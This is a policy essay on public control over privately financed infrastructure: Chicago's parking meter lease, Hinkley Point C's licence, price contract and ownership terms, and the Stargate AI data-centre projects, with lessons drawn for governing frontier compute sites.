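The Chicago Office of Inspector General concluded in 2009 that the city had sold the meter concession too cheaply. Its *Advisory on the City’s Monitoring of Concessionaire MWBE Compliance* (2024) restates the estimate that the meters would have been worth $2.13 billion to the city under the same terms, about $974 million more than it received. This assumes that the council would have raised rates as steeply on its own, from $3.50 to $6.50 an hour in the city centre between 2009 and 2013, which it might not have done. Still, a 2022 audit found that CPM had already recovered its whole investment and another $502.5 million, with 61 years left in the concession.

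Renegotiation in 2013 helped somewhat. The two sides settled several disputes, and the city took over the true-up accounting. The Metropolitan Planning Council's *Innovative Infrastructure Delivery* estimated that the new terms would save $1 billion.

The city got another chance when CPM's owners put the company up for sale in 2024, because the lease requires the council to approve a new owner. The city made the highest bid, $3.2 billion, and then withdrew. It would have had to borrow billions and pledge all the meter revenue, parking fines and taxes to repay the debt. On 29 September 2026 the council voted 46–3 to let the investment firm Stonepeak buy CPM for $2.53 billion, according to WTTW News' *Chicago’s Parking Meters Have Been Sold, Again. Here’s What to Know* (2026). Not adjusted for inflation, that is more than twice what the city received for the full 75-year lease.

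The city did gain from its right to approve the sale. Stonepeak will pay it $75 million and 5% of profits, which the city expects to total $376.2 million over 57 years. More than a dozen council members also refused to support the sale unless Stonepeak sold an airline that carried out deportation flights, and Stonepeak announced that sale the day before the vote. But the council faced an approval deadline, and city officials warned that missing it could cost millions of dollars in arbitration (Kwon and Turtinen, 2026, *Chicago parking meter vote expected Friday*). A government stuck with a bad contract for an AI site could bargain in the same way when the site changed hands, if it had kept a right to approve the buyer.

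### Do investors need this protection?

Infrastructure investors pay upfront and earn their money back over decades, while a government can change the rules at any time. If Chicago had not been required to compensate investors, it could have taken the $1.157 billion and made parking free the next day. The Reason Foundation defends the SR 91 clause on the same grounds, arguing that nobody will buy a toll road's bonds if the state can build unlimited free lanes beside it. If investors had refused, California might have had no new lanes in 1995.

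A clause like Chicago's also leaves the final decision with elected officials, who can still build a bus lane if they think it is worth more than the meters. Removing a meter cost the city revenue before 2008 too, and under the lease the city has received payment for that revenue in advance.

The 2008 council used the advance payment to help fill a budget gap, but councils up to 2084 will have to make payments under the lease. Someone who votes in Chicago in 2060 will have had no say in the deal and will still have to pay to change a street. Peltin quotes In the Public Interest, a research group, which concluded that the lease limits or eliminates the public's ability to make important transport decisions "for decades".

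This is a better argument against long, broad compensation clauses than against compensation itself. Chicago could have agreed to compensate investors if the council abolished parking charges, but not for the city's response to a pandemic.

### Would a new AI rule trigger a payment?

If a lease, tax agreement or purchase contract for an AI site contained a clause like Chicago's, a new safety or security rule might trigger compensation, depending mainly on who else had to bear the rule's cost.

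Chicago must compensate CPM for what the lease calls an "adverse action". This is an act of the city, county or state, including a new law, that materially lowers the value of the concession and principally burdens CPM "or other operators of on-street metered parking systems". General taxes and general rules for public parking lots don't count. Otherwise CPM must obey new laws at its own expense.

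The phrase about other operators would matter a great deal for AI. Only a few companies own frontier compute sites, so a safety law can apply equally to all of them and still burden almost nobody else. Under a contract with "frontier compute sites" in place of "on-street metered parking systems", such a law would be treated as if the government had aimed it at the company.

| New rule | Would the host government have to pay? |
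|---|---|
| A state raises taxes on all businesses | No |
| A state requires all large employers to improve their computer security | No, because most of the cost falls on others |
| A state requires every frontier compute site to protect model weights | Probably, if this materially lowers the site's value |
| A city requires more guards at one named campus | Yes, if this materially lowers the site's value |
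| A city halts work because the site's owner broke an existing law | No |
| A city halts work because a tenant broke an existing law | Possibly, because the exception covers only the owner's illegal acts |
| Congress requires testing of all frontier models | No, because the clause covers only the city, county and state |

The clause would protect only the company that signed the contract. At River Bend, for example, a testing rule would mainly affect Anthropic, but Hut 8 could claim only for its own losses, which might be small if its tenant still had to pay the rent.

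When the clause does apply, the bill can be very large. Chicago's lease entitles CPM to be put back in the same economic position, so the city must pay up front for the revenue CPM would lose over the rest of the term. CPM can instead end the lease and claim the value of the whole concession. The city also has to pay for acts of the county and state, which it doesn't control. If a small local government signed similar terms for an AI campus, a state security law could leave it owing more than it could pay.

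Other contracts could have the same effect. A tax agreement might promise to refund any new charge aimed at data centres, which could include a fee for safety inspections. A ministry that had reserved computing time might have to keep paying for it during a shutdown that the government ordered.

It is unclear whether any published AI site agreement contains such a term. It could appear under headings such as "change in law", "adverse action" or "tax stabilisation", so a search for "compensation" could miss it. A government still negotiating can avoid the problem by explicitly exempting safety and security rules, including those that apply to only one site. Investors will worry that the government could then call any rule a safety rule. A reasonable compromise would be to let an independent arbitrator decide whether the government had applied the label honestly.

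## Hinkley Point C nuclear power station

Hinkley Point C is a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset, in south-west England. It has two reactors of a French design, the EPR, and should supply about 7% of Great Britain's electricity. The French energy company EDF controls the project through a subsidiary, NNB Generation Company, and the Chinese state-owned company China General Nuclear (CGN) holds a minority stake. The British government owns no shares in the project.

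Britain still has a lot of power over the plant, from three separate sources. A regulator licenses it, and only the licence lets anyone stop an unsafe reactor. A government-owned company has agreed a price for the plant's electricity, and ministers can block the plant's sale. These powers are easy to confuse, partly because the government settled the price and the ownership terms in the same month of 2016.

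### The safety licence

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 makes it illegal to install or operate a reactor without a site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a statutory body, has broad discretion over whether to grant one and on what terms, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. A company that ONR turns down has no right of appeal, though it can ask a court to review the decision.

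ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a guide for applicants, sets out the licensing process, which the applicant pays for. The company submits a description of the plant, evidence that the site is suitable, and plans for emergencies, waste and security. It also has to develop a *safety case*, a documented argument, with evidence, that the plant will be safe. ONR examines the organisation as well as the design, and may ask a new company to practise working under the licence rules before they bind it.

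Every licence carries the same 36 standard conditions, which cover matters such as staff training, incidents, regular safety reviews and changes to the plant. One requires the company to keep enough money and qualified people to run the site safely. Another lets ONR order the company to shut down an operation.

ONR also controls the project stage by stage. It can designate a *hold point*, where work must stop until ONR consents to the next step. In October 2016, ONR told the company to seek consent before pouring the first concrete for the base of reactor 1. In July 2023 it also required consent for the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the fuel, starting with moving the vessel out of its store on the site (ONR, 2025). Other hold points typically come before fuel arrives and before the first chain reaction. ONR can add more at any stage, and its *Licence condition handbook* lets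 it revise or withdraw a consent it has given.

Each site has a safety inspector and a security inspector. Under the Energy Act 2013, inspectors can enter at any reasonable time, take documents and samples, question staff, and prohibit work that risks serious injury. The company needs an approved security plan before it gets a licence and must update the plan when the risks change.

None of these powers depends on who finances the plant, and the 36 licence conditions would be the same if the Treasury had paid for everything. ONR first licensed Hinkley Point C in November 2012, almost three years before CGN agreed to its stake and almost four years before the price contract was signed.

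Financing can affect licensing when it affects who is in charge. In 2022 ONR refused a site licence for Sizewell C, a planned plant of the same design in Suffolk, because issues with its shareholders' agreement and land ownership were unresolved, according to The Construction Index's *Sizewell C secures nuclear site licence*. ONR granted the licence after the company had resolved both (ONR, 2024).

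ONR requires a licensee to be the "controlling mind" of its own site. A parent company can supply money and strategy, but the licensee must have independent authority at the site and enough expertise to judge its contractors' work. The licensee cannot sell or transfer the licence, so a new operator has to apply for its own.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation would not accept a landlord as the licensee if another company ran the reactor. A similar rule for AI would fix the problem at River Bend, where the landlord trains no models. A regulator could refuse to let training start until the company doing the training held the licence, so safety duties would not have to be passed down a chain of leases.

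### The price contract

Private companies were unwilling to build nuclear plants in Britain at market prices because forecast revenues did not cover the high upfront costs and other risks, according to the National Audit Office's *Hinkley Point summary* (2017). In September 2016 the project company therefore signed a *contract for difference* with the government-owned Low Carbon Contracts Company. The contract sets a *strike price* of £92.50 per megawatt-hour in 2012 prices, which rises with consumer inflation and applies for 35 years from the start of generation. Electricity consumers pay the company the difference through their bills when the market price is below the strike price, and the company pays the difference back when it is above.

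Suppose consumer prices have risen 40% since 2012 and the market price is £80. At full output the plant produces about 3,200 megawatt-hours every hour, so:

- Strike price: £92.50 × 1.4 = £129.50
- Top-up per megawatt-hour: £129.50 − £80 = £49.50
- Top-up per hour: £49.50 × 3,200 = £158,400

If the market price rose to £150, the company would instead pay back £20.50 per megawatt-hour, or £65,600 an hour. The contract uses an average market price from the previous six-month season, so the company can gain or lose a little depending on the price it gets for its electricity. The National Audit Office's *Hinkley Point C* (2017) put the present value of all future top-ups at £30 billion.

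The government got surprisingly little control for that money. The Low Carbon Contracts Company's *Contract for Difference for Hinkley Point C* (2016) runs to more than 400 pages, mostly about payments. The developer must report its construction costs, and if it builds the plant for less than expected, the strike price falls so that consumers receive half of the first £1 billion saved and three-quarters of anything beyond that. Overspending does not raise the price under this formula. The Low Carbon Contracts Company can also end the contract if the plant is not finished by a final deadline, originally November 2033.

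The company sells its electricity on the open market, so the contract doesn't reserve any for the government. The price mechanism also doesn't let anyone order a reactor to shut down. A government that offered an AI company the same deal for computing time would guarantee the site's income without gaining any say over who used the computers or what they trained.

The contract affects what it costs to use safety powers. Investors can claim compensation for some changes in law, including laws aimed specifically at nuclear plants, but not for a change that is only "a continuous improvement or development of good practice" in the industry. If engineers discover that a type of valve tends to stick and ONR demands a better one, the company pays. This is close to the safety exemption that Chicago's parking lease lacked.

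Investors did get protection against a change in how regulators judge safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a company to reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, a company might have to spend £10 million to prevent £8 million of expected harm, but not £500 million. If ONR replaced that test with a stricter one, the company could claim the extra cost. This is a sensible way to divide the risk, since investors accept that individual demands will change as long as the underlying standard doesn't. Similar protection would be hard to write into an AI contract today because there is no settled standard for judging AI safety.

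A separate agreement covers permanent closure. The UK government's *Hinkley Point C*, a summary of the contracts, says investors have protection against a "political shut down" by a British, EU or international authority. Closure because of a cracked reactor vessel would not obviously qualify. But if Parliament banned nuclear power after an accident abroad, as Germany's did after Fukushima, Britain might have to compensate EDF and CGN.

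The public also has some rights to environmental information from the project company. In 2024 the company refused to process a request from the campaign group Fish Legal under environmental information law. The Upper Tribunal ruled against it in 2026, holding that it counts as a public authority for this purpose (Carey, 2026, *Hinkley Point C subsidiary must comply with environmental information rules, UTT rules*). A private owner of a national AI site might also have public duties that are not in its contracts.

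### Who may own the plant

CGN agreed to take 33.5% of Hinkley in October 2015, leaving EDF with 66.5%, according to the UK government's *Hinkley Point C to power six million UK homes*. EDF's board approved the investment on 28 July 2016. Theresa May's government, which had taken office two weeks earlier, then announced that it wanted to re-examine the project. On 15 September it decided to go ahead. EDF (2016) said the terms were the ones its board had already approved. The strike price was still £92.50, but the government had gained some control over who could own the plant.

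The British government got this control through an exchange of letters. In EDF's *Hinkley Point C* (2016), the company's chief executive wrote that EDF intended to keep more than half of the votes during construction, and that he would ask the board to acknowledge that selling below that level needed British consent. He also wrote that he did not expect EDF to use a £2 billion government guarantee it had negotiated earlier. A government that relies on conditions attached to a guarantee could lose that control if the company decides it doesn't need the guarantee.

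The undertaking on EDF's stake covers only the construction period. For later sales, the UK government's *Government confirms Hinkley Point C project following new agreement in principle* cited existing legal powers and a promised new law. It also announced that the state would take a special share in every nuclear plant after Hinkley, so that nobody could sell a significant stake without the government's knowledge or consent. Hinkley was exempt, presumably because reopening the ownership terms might have lost the government the deal.

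ONR must now also collect information on ownership. Licensees must report any ownership change of 5% or more, or a smaller one that brings the right to appoint a board member, within 10 days of learning about it. ONR then has five days to tell the energy department. These reports give ministers a warning, but they need another power to stop the sale.

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer has needed government approval since January 2022 before taking more than 25% of a company that does certain work in sensitive sectors, including civil nuclear power and some kinds of AI. Without approval, the purchase is void. Ministers can also review other deals that may threaten national security, and can impose conditions on them, block them or reverse them. They could, for example, let a foreign fund buy shares in a data-centre company but bar the fund's staff from the server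 rooms.

The business secretary, Greg Clark, said in 2016 that the new measures would "enhance security". They made it harder for an unwelcome buyer to take over, but they did not add guards or inspectors at Hinkley, and CGN kept its stake. A government that is worried about an investor can object most easily before that investor has paid for a third of the project.

The British government removed CGN from Sizewell C in 2022 by buying out its stake. At Hinkley Point C, CGN met its original funding commitment in late 2023 and then stopped contributing, which left EDF to cover the rest. It is unclear whether CGN stopped because of the Sizewell C buyout. Even so, a government that wants to push out a foreign investor is likely to need another source of money.

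### Costs and delays

When the parties signed the contract, EDF expected to finish the plant for £18 billion and generate its first electricity in 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the cost had reached £26 billion by the contract's 2022 update. EDF announced further increases in January 2024 and February 2026.

| Date of estimate | Construction cost | First reactor due |
|---|---|---|
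| September 2016 | £18 billion | 2025 |
| 2022 | £26 billion | 2027 |
| January 2024 | £31–35 billion | 2029–2031 |
| February 2026 | £35 billion | 2030 |

The later figures are in 2015 prices, while EDF called the original £18 billion nominal and the National Audit Office described it as being in 2016 prices. The comparison is therefore inexact, but it gives a cost overrun of roughly 95%, which is bad but not unusual for a nuclear plant.

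British consumers do not pay for the overrun. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that Hinkley's investors get no support or return until the plant starts generating, and that the strike price does not rise to cover extra building costs. EDF and CGN therefore bear the increase. The French state has owned all of EDF since 2023, so most of it ultimately falls on French taxpayers. British consumers still lose out from the delay, because they have to get their electricity elsewhere for at least five more years.

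The British government has helped the project by giving it more time instead of money. In November 2022 it moved the final deadline from 2033 to 2036, citing COVID-19 and the outcome of its negotiations with CGN over Sizewell C. Like the longer concession for the Channel Tunnel, the extension cost the Treasury nothing at first, but it weakened the government's main contractual threat against a late builder.

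Investors were unwilling to take the same risk again, so at Sizewell C consumers start paying during construction. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026), a report by MPs, examines the case where the plant costs £47.7 billion, the top of the official range. Consumers could then pay £9.8 billion more during construction and another £12 billion over the plant's 60-year life, while private investors would have to add only £30 million. The public provides most of the finance and takes most of the risk, yet the government gave up majority control and will rely on its influence in the boardroom. The committee called it "a terrible deal". The public is paying more for Sizewell C than for Hinkley, but the government did not gain control in proportion.

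Stephen Thomas, an emeritus professor of energy policy, argues in Policy Brief's *Abandon Hinkley Point C, Sizewell C and Wylfa* (2026) that cancelling the three projects would save consumers £93–133 billion. The case for cancelling Hinkley is weaker than that total suggests, because its investors have already paid for most of the construction. They might also claim compensation for a political shutdown if ministers closed the plant by law.

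### Did British safety rules raise the cost?

In January 2024 the project company said in a newsletter that it had made 7,000 design changes "to meet British regulations", which required 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. Many journalists repeated this as evidence that ONR had driven up the cost.

ONR (2024) investigated but could not identify the 7,000 changes. It believed that about 5,000 dated from the basic design phase and 2,000 from the detailed design. Only 7% of the detailed design changes significantly affected safety, cost or schedule, and only some of those related to nuclear safety. The company told ONR that the main works needed 21% more concrete than estimated in 2010. ONR estimated that the changes it had influenced added less than 5% to the total, or at most about a quarter of the increase. It thought the rest probably came from causes such as ground conditions in Somerset,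 new buildings and lessons from earlier EPR projects.

Some changes certainly came from ONR. In the original design, the control systems and their backups all ran on software, and one company had originally developed both technologies, so a single bug might have disabled both. Regulators in other countries raised similar objections. The original insulation could also have come loose in an accident and clogged the filters that keep cooling water flowing. The company eventually replaced almost all of it in what it described as a recovery project lasting several years. EDF has adopted similar insulation for its next French design.

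ONR was reviewing its own work, so it had an interest in the answer. Its figures for concrete were also better than its figures for cost, and it had no cost figures for the insulation. A change that adds little concrete can still be expensive if engineers have to redo thousands of drawings. ONR accepted that the changes had taken more effort than EDF expected. But it had discussed almost all of the major changes with EDF between 2008 and 2012, years before EDF set its £18 billion budget. EDF also never argued that any of them was grossly disproportionate, which was the legal way to resist them. The claim that British nuclear rules explain the overrun is therefore weak.

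EDF has a better case about environmental rules, which other regulators enforce. It says that fish protection at Hinkley cost more than £700 million and that the company faced six years of regulatory delays over a device meant to scare fish away with sound.

### Could a government license AI in the same way?

Frontier compute sites have no equivalent of ONR, with the power to withhold consent at each stage and settled technical standards for deciding when to give it. A government could create the first of these by passing a law. The consent points might look like this:

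| Nuclear hold point | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| First structural concrete | Installing enough chips to train a frontier model |
| Fuel arrives on site | Starting a large training run |
| First chain reaction | First use of the finished model inside the company |
| Major change to the plant | Retraining the model or giving it powerful new tools |

The standards would be much harder to reproduce for AI. For the reactor vessel, ONR expected tests of how well the steel resists cracking, calculations of how large a flaw it can tolerate, and proof that inspectors could find a flaw of that size. Engineers have spent decades agreeing on these methods. AI researchers have no comparable way to show that a model won't help with a cyberattack, although they can show that one will.

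Supporters of licensing can reply that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and makes the company prove that it has met them, rather than using a fixed rulebook. This suits a new technology and is a good reason not to wait for perfect standards, but the regulator would still need staff able to judge the proof.

Critics also object that licensing would protect the largest companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that it would concentrate the AI market and become harder to enforce as training got cheaper. Nuclear licensing does favour big firms, because an applicant has to pay the regulator's fees and build a large safety organisation before it earns anything. Setting a high computing threshold for AI licensing would spare small developers but miss dangerous models that need little computing power.

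Speed is another problem. ONR began assessing the EPR design in 2008, and builders poured Hinkley's first permanent concrete in 2017. An AI model would be obsolete long before nine years had passed. Even changing an existing nuclear licence can take a few months to over a year.

The most serious objection is that a reactor stays where it is, whereas an AI developer can train its next model abroad and sell access to it in Britain. Thieves can also copy a model's weights, and no site licence would bind whoever ran the copy. So a government would also need rules on the sale and use of models.

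These objections apply much less to security. A data centre takes months or years to build, so inspectors could check its guards, locks and networks during construction without delaying a training run. The government could then keep the most valuable models off the site until it had approved the security plan, just as ONR approves a site's security plan before granting a nuclear licence.

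## Stargate in the United States and Britain

Nobody could build Hinkley Point C without a nuclear licence, and EDF would not build it without a price contract. Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, needed neither a licence nor a price contract. The US government endorsed it, and Britain later endorsed a smaller version. The companies changed their plans within about a year of each announcement, so the two projects are a good test of what a government can do when companies change a project it has endorsed.

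### The White House announcement

President Trump announced Stargate on 21 January 2025, his first full day in office. According to Fortune (2025), he appeared with the heads of OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and with the founder of the software and cloud computing company Oracle. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its first shareholders would be SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

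The federal government pledged no money. SoftBank was to raise part of the first $100 billion from outside lenders, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025). Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, said SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disputed this, according to *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* (Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues, 2025). Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity. He could have asked for something in return, but he announced no conditions.

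OpenAI called Stargate a "strategic capability" for national security. But according to Data Center Dynamics, OpenAI would have exclusive use of the data centres, so the US government gained no access to them. The government also announced no terms for testing models or protecting their weights. The day before Stargate was announced, Trump had revoked a 2023 order by President Biden that required officials to collect safety-test results from developers of the most powerful models, and reports on very large computing clusters. The government was therefore reducing its demands just before the announcement, when a sponsor has the most influence.

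### What became of the venture

In January 2025, "Stargate" was the name of a company. By September, SoftBank (2025) was using the name for "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform" when it announced five more American sites. Together with the first site, in Abilene, Texas, and projects with the cloud company CoreWeave, these brought planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts and planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years. According to Bisnow, a property news service, the partners had started using the name for a range of deals that gave OpenAI computing capacity. OpenAI also used the name in Britain and the United Arab Emirates.

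Some of the largest deals left out SoftBank, the venture's main financier. Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank* described OpenAI's agreement to pay more than $30 billion a year for data centres around the country. That agreement and a smaller contract with CoreWeave gave OpenAI almost as much capacity as the partners had first pledged for Stargate.

The original venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. Its account relies on three unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, in February 2026. They said the partners had argued over who was responsible for what. The Information also reported an industry joke that Stargate was less a master plan than a "vibe". SoftBank's looser use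 of the name is consistent with what the sources said, though anonymous sources can have grudges.

Construction went ahead anyway. In January 2026 Bisnow counted one site partly in operation, at Abilene, and five more campuses in development: two in Texas and one each in Michigan, Ohio and New Mexico. Different developers were working on them, rather than the company the sponsor had endorsed.

If Washington had negotiated conditions, such as model testing, with the joint venture, it would now hold a contract with a company that runs no sites. The Channel Tunnel's safety duties avoided this problem because they bound whoever held the concession. A government that endorses a project before its structure is settled should therefore get promises from the AI developer itself that cover any site the developer uses.

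### Abilene, layer by layer

The Abilene project involves at least five layers of private companies. Lancium, an energy company, developed the campus and its connection to the Texas grid. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, builds the data centres and owns them through a joint venture with Primary Digital Infrastructure and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, which also invested in Meta's Hyperion. JPMorgan Chase has lent much of the money. Oracle rents the buildings from Crusoe, fills them with Nvidia chips and sells the computing time to OpenAI.

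| Layer | Company | What a public body can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Campus and power | Lancium | State rules on connecting to the grid and on cutting use in an emergency |
| Buildings | Crusoe and its co-investors | Building and fire codes, air permits for gas turbines, terms of the local tax agreement |
| Loans | JPMorgan Chase | Ordinary banking law, with nothing specific to the site |
| Computing | Oracle | Federal export rules on the chips |
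| Models | OpenAI | California's law on frontier AI, conditions that two states set in 2025 |

The White House does not appear in the table because its endorsement gave it no enforceable rights. Federal agencies have some powers over these companies, such as export controls, but they had those powers before the announcement and have the same powers over companies that Trump never endorsed.

The strongest public safety rules for a model trained in Abilene come from other states. A California law in force since January 2026 applies directly to OpenAI. It requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights, and to report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law mostly requires companies to disclose and follow their own plans, so it sets no minimum standard of security.

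California and Delaware got more from OpenAI in October 2025, when the company wanted to reorganise its business as a for-profit corporation under a nonprofit parent. Neither state had money in the company, but their attorneys general could have challenged the plan in court. To avoid that, OpenAI agreed in writing, among other things, that a safety committee of the nonprofit could halt the release of a model. The states cannot order a halt themselves, so the arrangement depends on the committee's independence.

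OpenAI declined to take more space at Abilene in early 2026. The Information reported in March that OpenAI had made the decision several weeks earlier. The White House's endorsement did not oblige the company to expand, and the local authorities probably had no claim either, unless their tax agreement required the expansion.

### Electricity, taxes and zoning

Texas has strong control over any site that needs its grid. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, tightened the connection rules for customers that draw at least 75 megawatts. It also requires those that connect after 2025 to be ready to cut their power use when supply on the grid runs short.

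Governor Greg Abbott went further in August 2026. The Texas Tribune reported that he paused approvals for new data centres until state agencies had audited them. The agencies would ask each project about:

- its tax breaks
- its use of power and water
- its cooling system
- what it had done to reduce harm to its neighbours
- who owned it

Abbott said that any project that failed should not get an electricity connection. A data centre cannot run without power, so this is a far stronger threat than withdrawing praise.

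In an interview released that Friday, Trump called the Texas policy "a mistake" but said he wasn't taking a position. His criticism did not lead to any grid connections. In a letter to Abbott on 7 August, OpenAI (2026) thanked him for setting clear expectations and wrote that it "stands ready to work with Texas to meet those expectations".

The order was limited. It covered projects seeking a connection, so the Abilene buildings that already had power were probably unaffected. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, pointed out that a pause "could be for one day" and accused him of taking millions from data-centre executives. The audit did not cover what a model could do or how well the company guarded it, though the question about ownership could help with security if it revealed a foreign investor. A state could add questions about guards and locks to the same audit, and it would have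 the same means of getting answers.

Tax agreements give local governments another set of rights. The Abilene project reportedly received an 85% reduction in local property tax for ten years. Texas law requires these agreements to let local authorities inspect the improvements and recover the lost tax if the owner fails to make them. The owner must also certify its compliance each year. The city can add any other term the owner accepts, so Abilene could have asked for an independent security inspection before granting the reduction.

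Another Stargate campus is under development in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. In September 2025 the county's commissioners approved up to $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds, which the county does not have to repay. Under New Mexico's system, a county that issues these bonds takes legal title to the project and leases it back to the company, which then pays little or no property tax. In return, the developers promised the county $360 million over 30 years. The county may therefore formally own one of the largest AI sites in the world while having no more say over the models than its lease provides. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* distinguished legal from operational control, and this arrangement is an unusually clear example of legal control without operational control.

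Local zoning can stop a project, but a small authority may not be able to afford to defend its decision in court. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, near Ann Arbor in Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for what became a Stargate campus. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued. The township settled within weeks and let the project proceed in exchange for limits on the site and about $14 million for purposes such as fire services and farmland protection. The board got less than it wanted, but it still secured more enforceable promises than the White House did. Texas counties have less leverage because they have almost no zoning powers. The Texas Tribune found that most of the state's planned data centres are in unincorporated areas, outside any city.

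On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local ballot measures that would restrict data centre construction in various ways, by CNBC's count, which Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B, a news organisation, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Such a measure can bind a developer that has the president's support, but it mostly affects future projects, because American courts often let a company finish a building if it had a valid permit and had started work before the rules changed.

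These state and local powers are firmer than the sponsor's, but they mainly concern land, water and electricity. A county that wants safer AI could threaten to refuse a permit, but a court might then require it to show how model testing relates to land use.

### OpenAI's November commitments

Two days after the vote, OpenAI published a set of promises to the places that host its data centres in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. The timing looks like a response to the events Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*. But OpenAI said it had been preparing the pledges before the election, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*. Both may be true, since Texas had paused approvals three months earlier and OpenAI had made one of the main promises in January.

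*OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its sites need, and to give financial assurances that protect other customers if it cancels or delays a project. It will draw less power when demand peaks, and will publish construction plans, noise projections and expected jobs before building. It will also stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials, apart from narrow protections for matters such as security and trade secrets. Each site will have its own published terms, called a "local compact", with annual updates.

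Who can enforce these promises depends on where OpenAI writes them down:

| Where the promise appears | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's website only | Nobody directly, though a state attorney general might sue if it amounted to deception |
| An electricity contract or tariff | The utility and the state's utility regulator |
| A tax or development agreement | The city or county that signed it |
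| A condition of a permit | The authority that issued the permit |
| A statute | Whichever official the statute names |

A local compact could fall into any of these rows. If OpenAI writes and publishes it alone, residents can complain to the contact person the company has promised to appoint, but if a county signs it in exchange for a tax reduction, the county can go to court. OpenAI has said a compact for a site in Ohio, partly on land controlled by the Energy Department, will turn the company's principles into "specific, public measures". Such measures would make broken promises easier to notice but would not create a penalty for breaking them.

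OpenAI asked lawmakers to make some of the commitments compulsory, including payment for electricity and limits on non-disclosure agreements. This would make those two enforceable and would also impose their costs on OpenAI's competitors. The listed commitments don't cover model testing or public access to computing time, and they don't require a company to tell a town what its data centre is training. They mention security mainly as a reason to keep some information private.

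### The proposed 5% stake

Equity would be a different route to influence. In July 2026 it became public that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its latest valuation of $852 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to put the same share into a public fund modelled on Alaska's fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money.

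Altman first suggested a government stake in early 2025. By June 2026, according to Semafor, the treasury secretary favoured using shares to fund savings accounts for children, while the commerce secretary preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea, and officials had made no decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reported that the two sides had set no terms. The talks concerned ownership and were separate from a dispute over whether OpenAI wanted federal loan guarantees.

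Axios said in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. No agreement appears to have followed.

OpenAI's offer, as reported, did not include a veto or a seat on the board. Ordinary shares usually carry votes, but 5% of the votes would give the holder little influence. Since the 2025 reorganisation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent has had the right to appoint the directors of the business, so even a much larger shareholder could struggle to change the company's policy on testing.

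The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is a discouraging precedent. In August 2025, the government converted grants into just under 10% of the company's shares. Patterson and Mallaby note in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that this made it Intel's largest shareholder. But it received no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A similar deal with OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in the company but almost no control.

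The U.S. Steel deal is a better model for a government that wants control. To get approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel, U.S. Steel gave Washington a special share with a veto over plant closures and some other decisions (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). The government could demand this because it had the legal power to block the merger. OpenAI was volunteering its shares, and it is unclear whether officials would have asked for a veto as well.

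A special share in an AI company might let the government forbid the company's sale, the transfer of its model weights abroad or the release of a model that had failed a test. This would have a major advantage over a stake in a data centre, because the government would be a shareholder in the company that trains the models. The government would still not control the guards and locks at Abilene, where other companies own the buildings and run the machines.

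Senator Bernie Sanders proposed much stronger rights in his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would take 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax payable in shares. Fortune (2026) reported that the fund would get votes and board seats, and that Sanders wrote the government could use it to block decisions that might harm Americans. The 50% stake shows how much ownership he thought a government would need to rely on its votes.

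A stake could also weaken regulation. Axios pointed out that the government would have a vested interest when it considered limiting the release of an OpenAI model. If a three-month delay were likely to cut the company's value by 10%, the public's 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, and the treasury secretary might well mention this to the officials running the safety tests. The fund might also receive little cash in return for the risk, because OpenAI isn't expected to pay normal dividends for a long time, and selling a large block of shares could push down the price.

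Mallaby suspects that Altman mainly wanted to signal to investors that the government supported him before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Investors who spoke to Axios called the offer a publicity stunt. A kinder reading is that Altman wanted the public to share in AI's profits, an idea he had discussed before. On either reading, the proposal was not mainly meant to give the government control.

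### Stargate UK

Britain's agreement with OpenAI began in July 2025 with a memorandum of understanding that was not legally binding. The two sides said they would explore investment in British AI infrastructure, encourage the use of AI in public services and share technical information on safety with the government's AI Security Institute.

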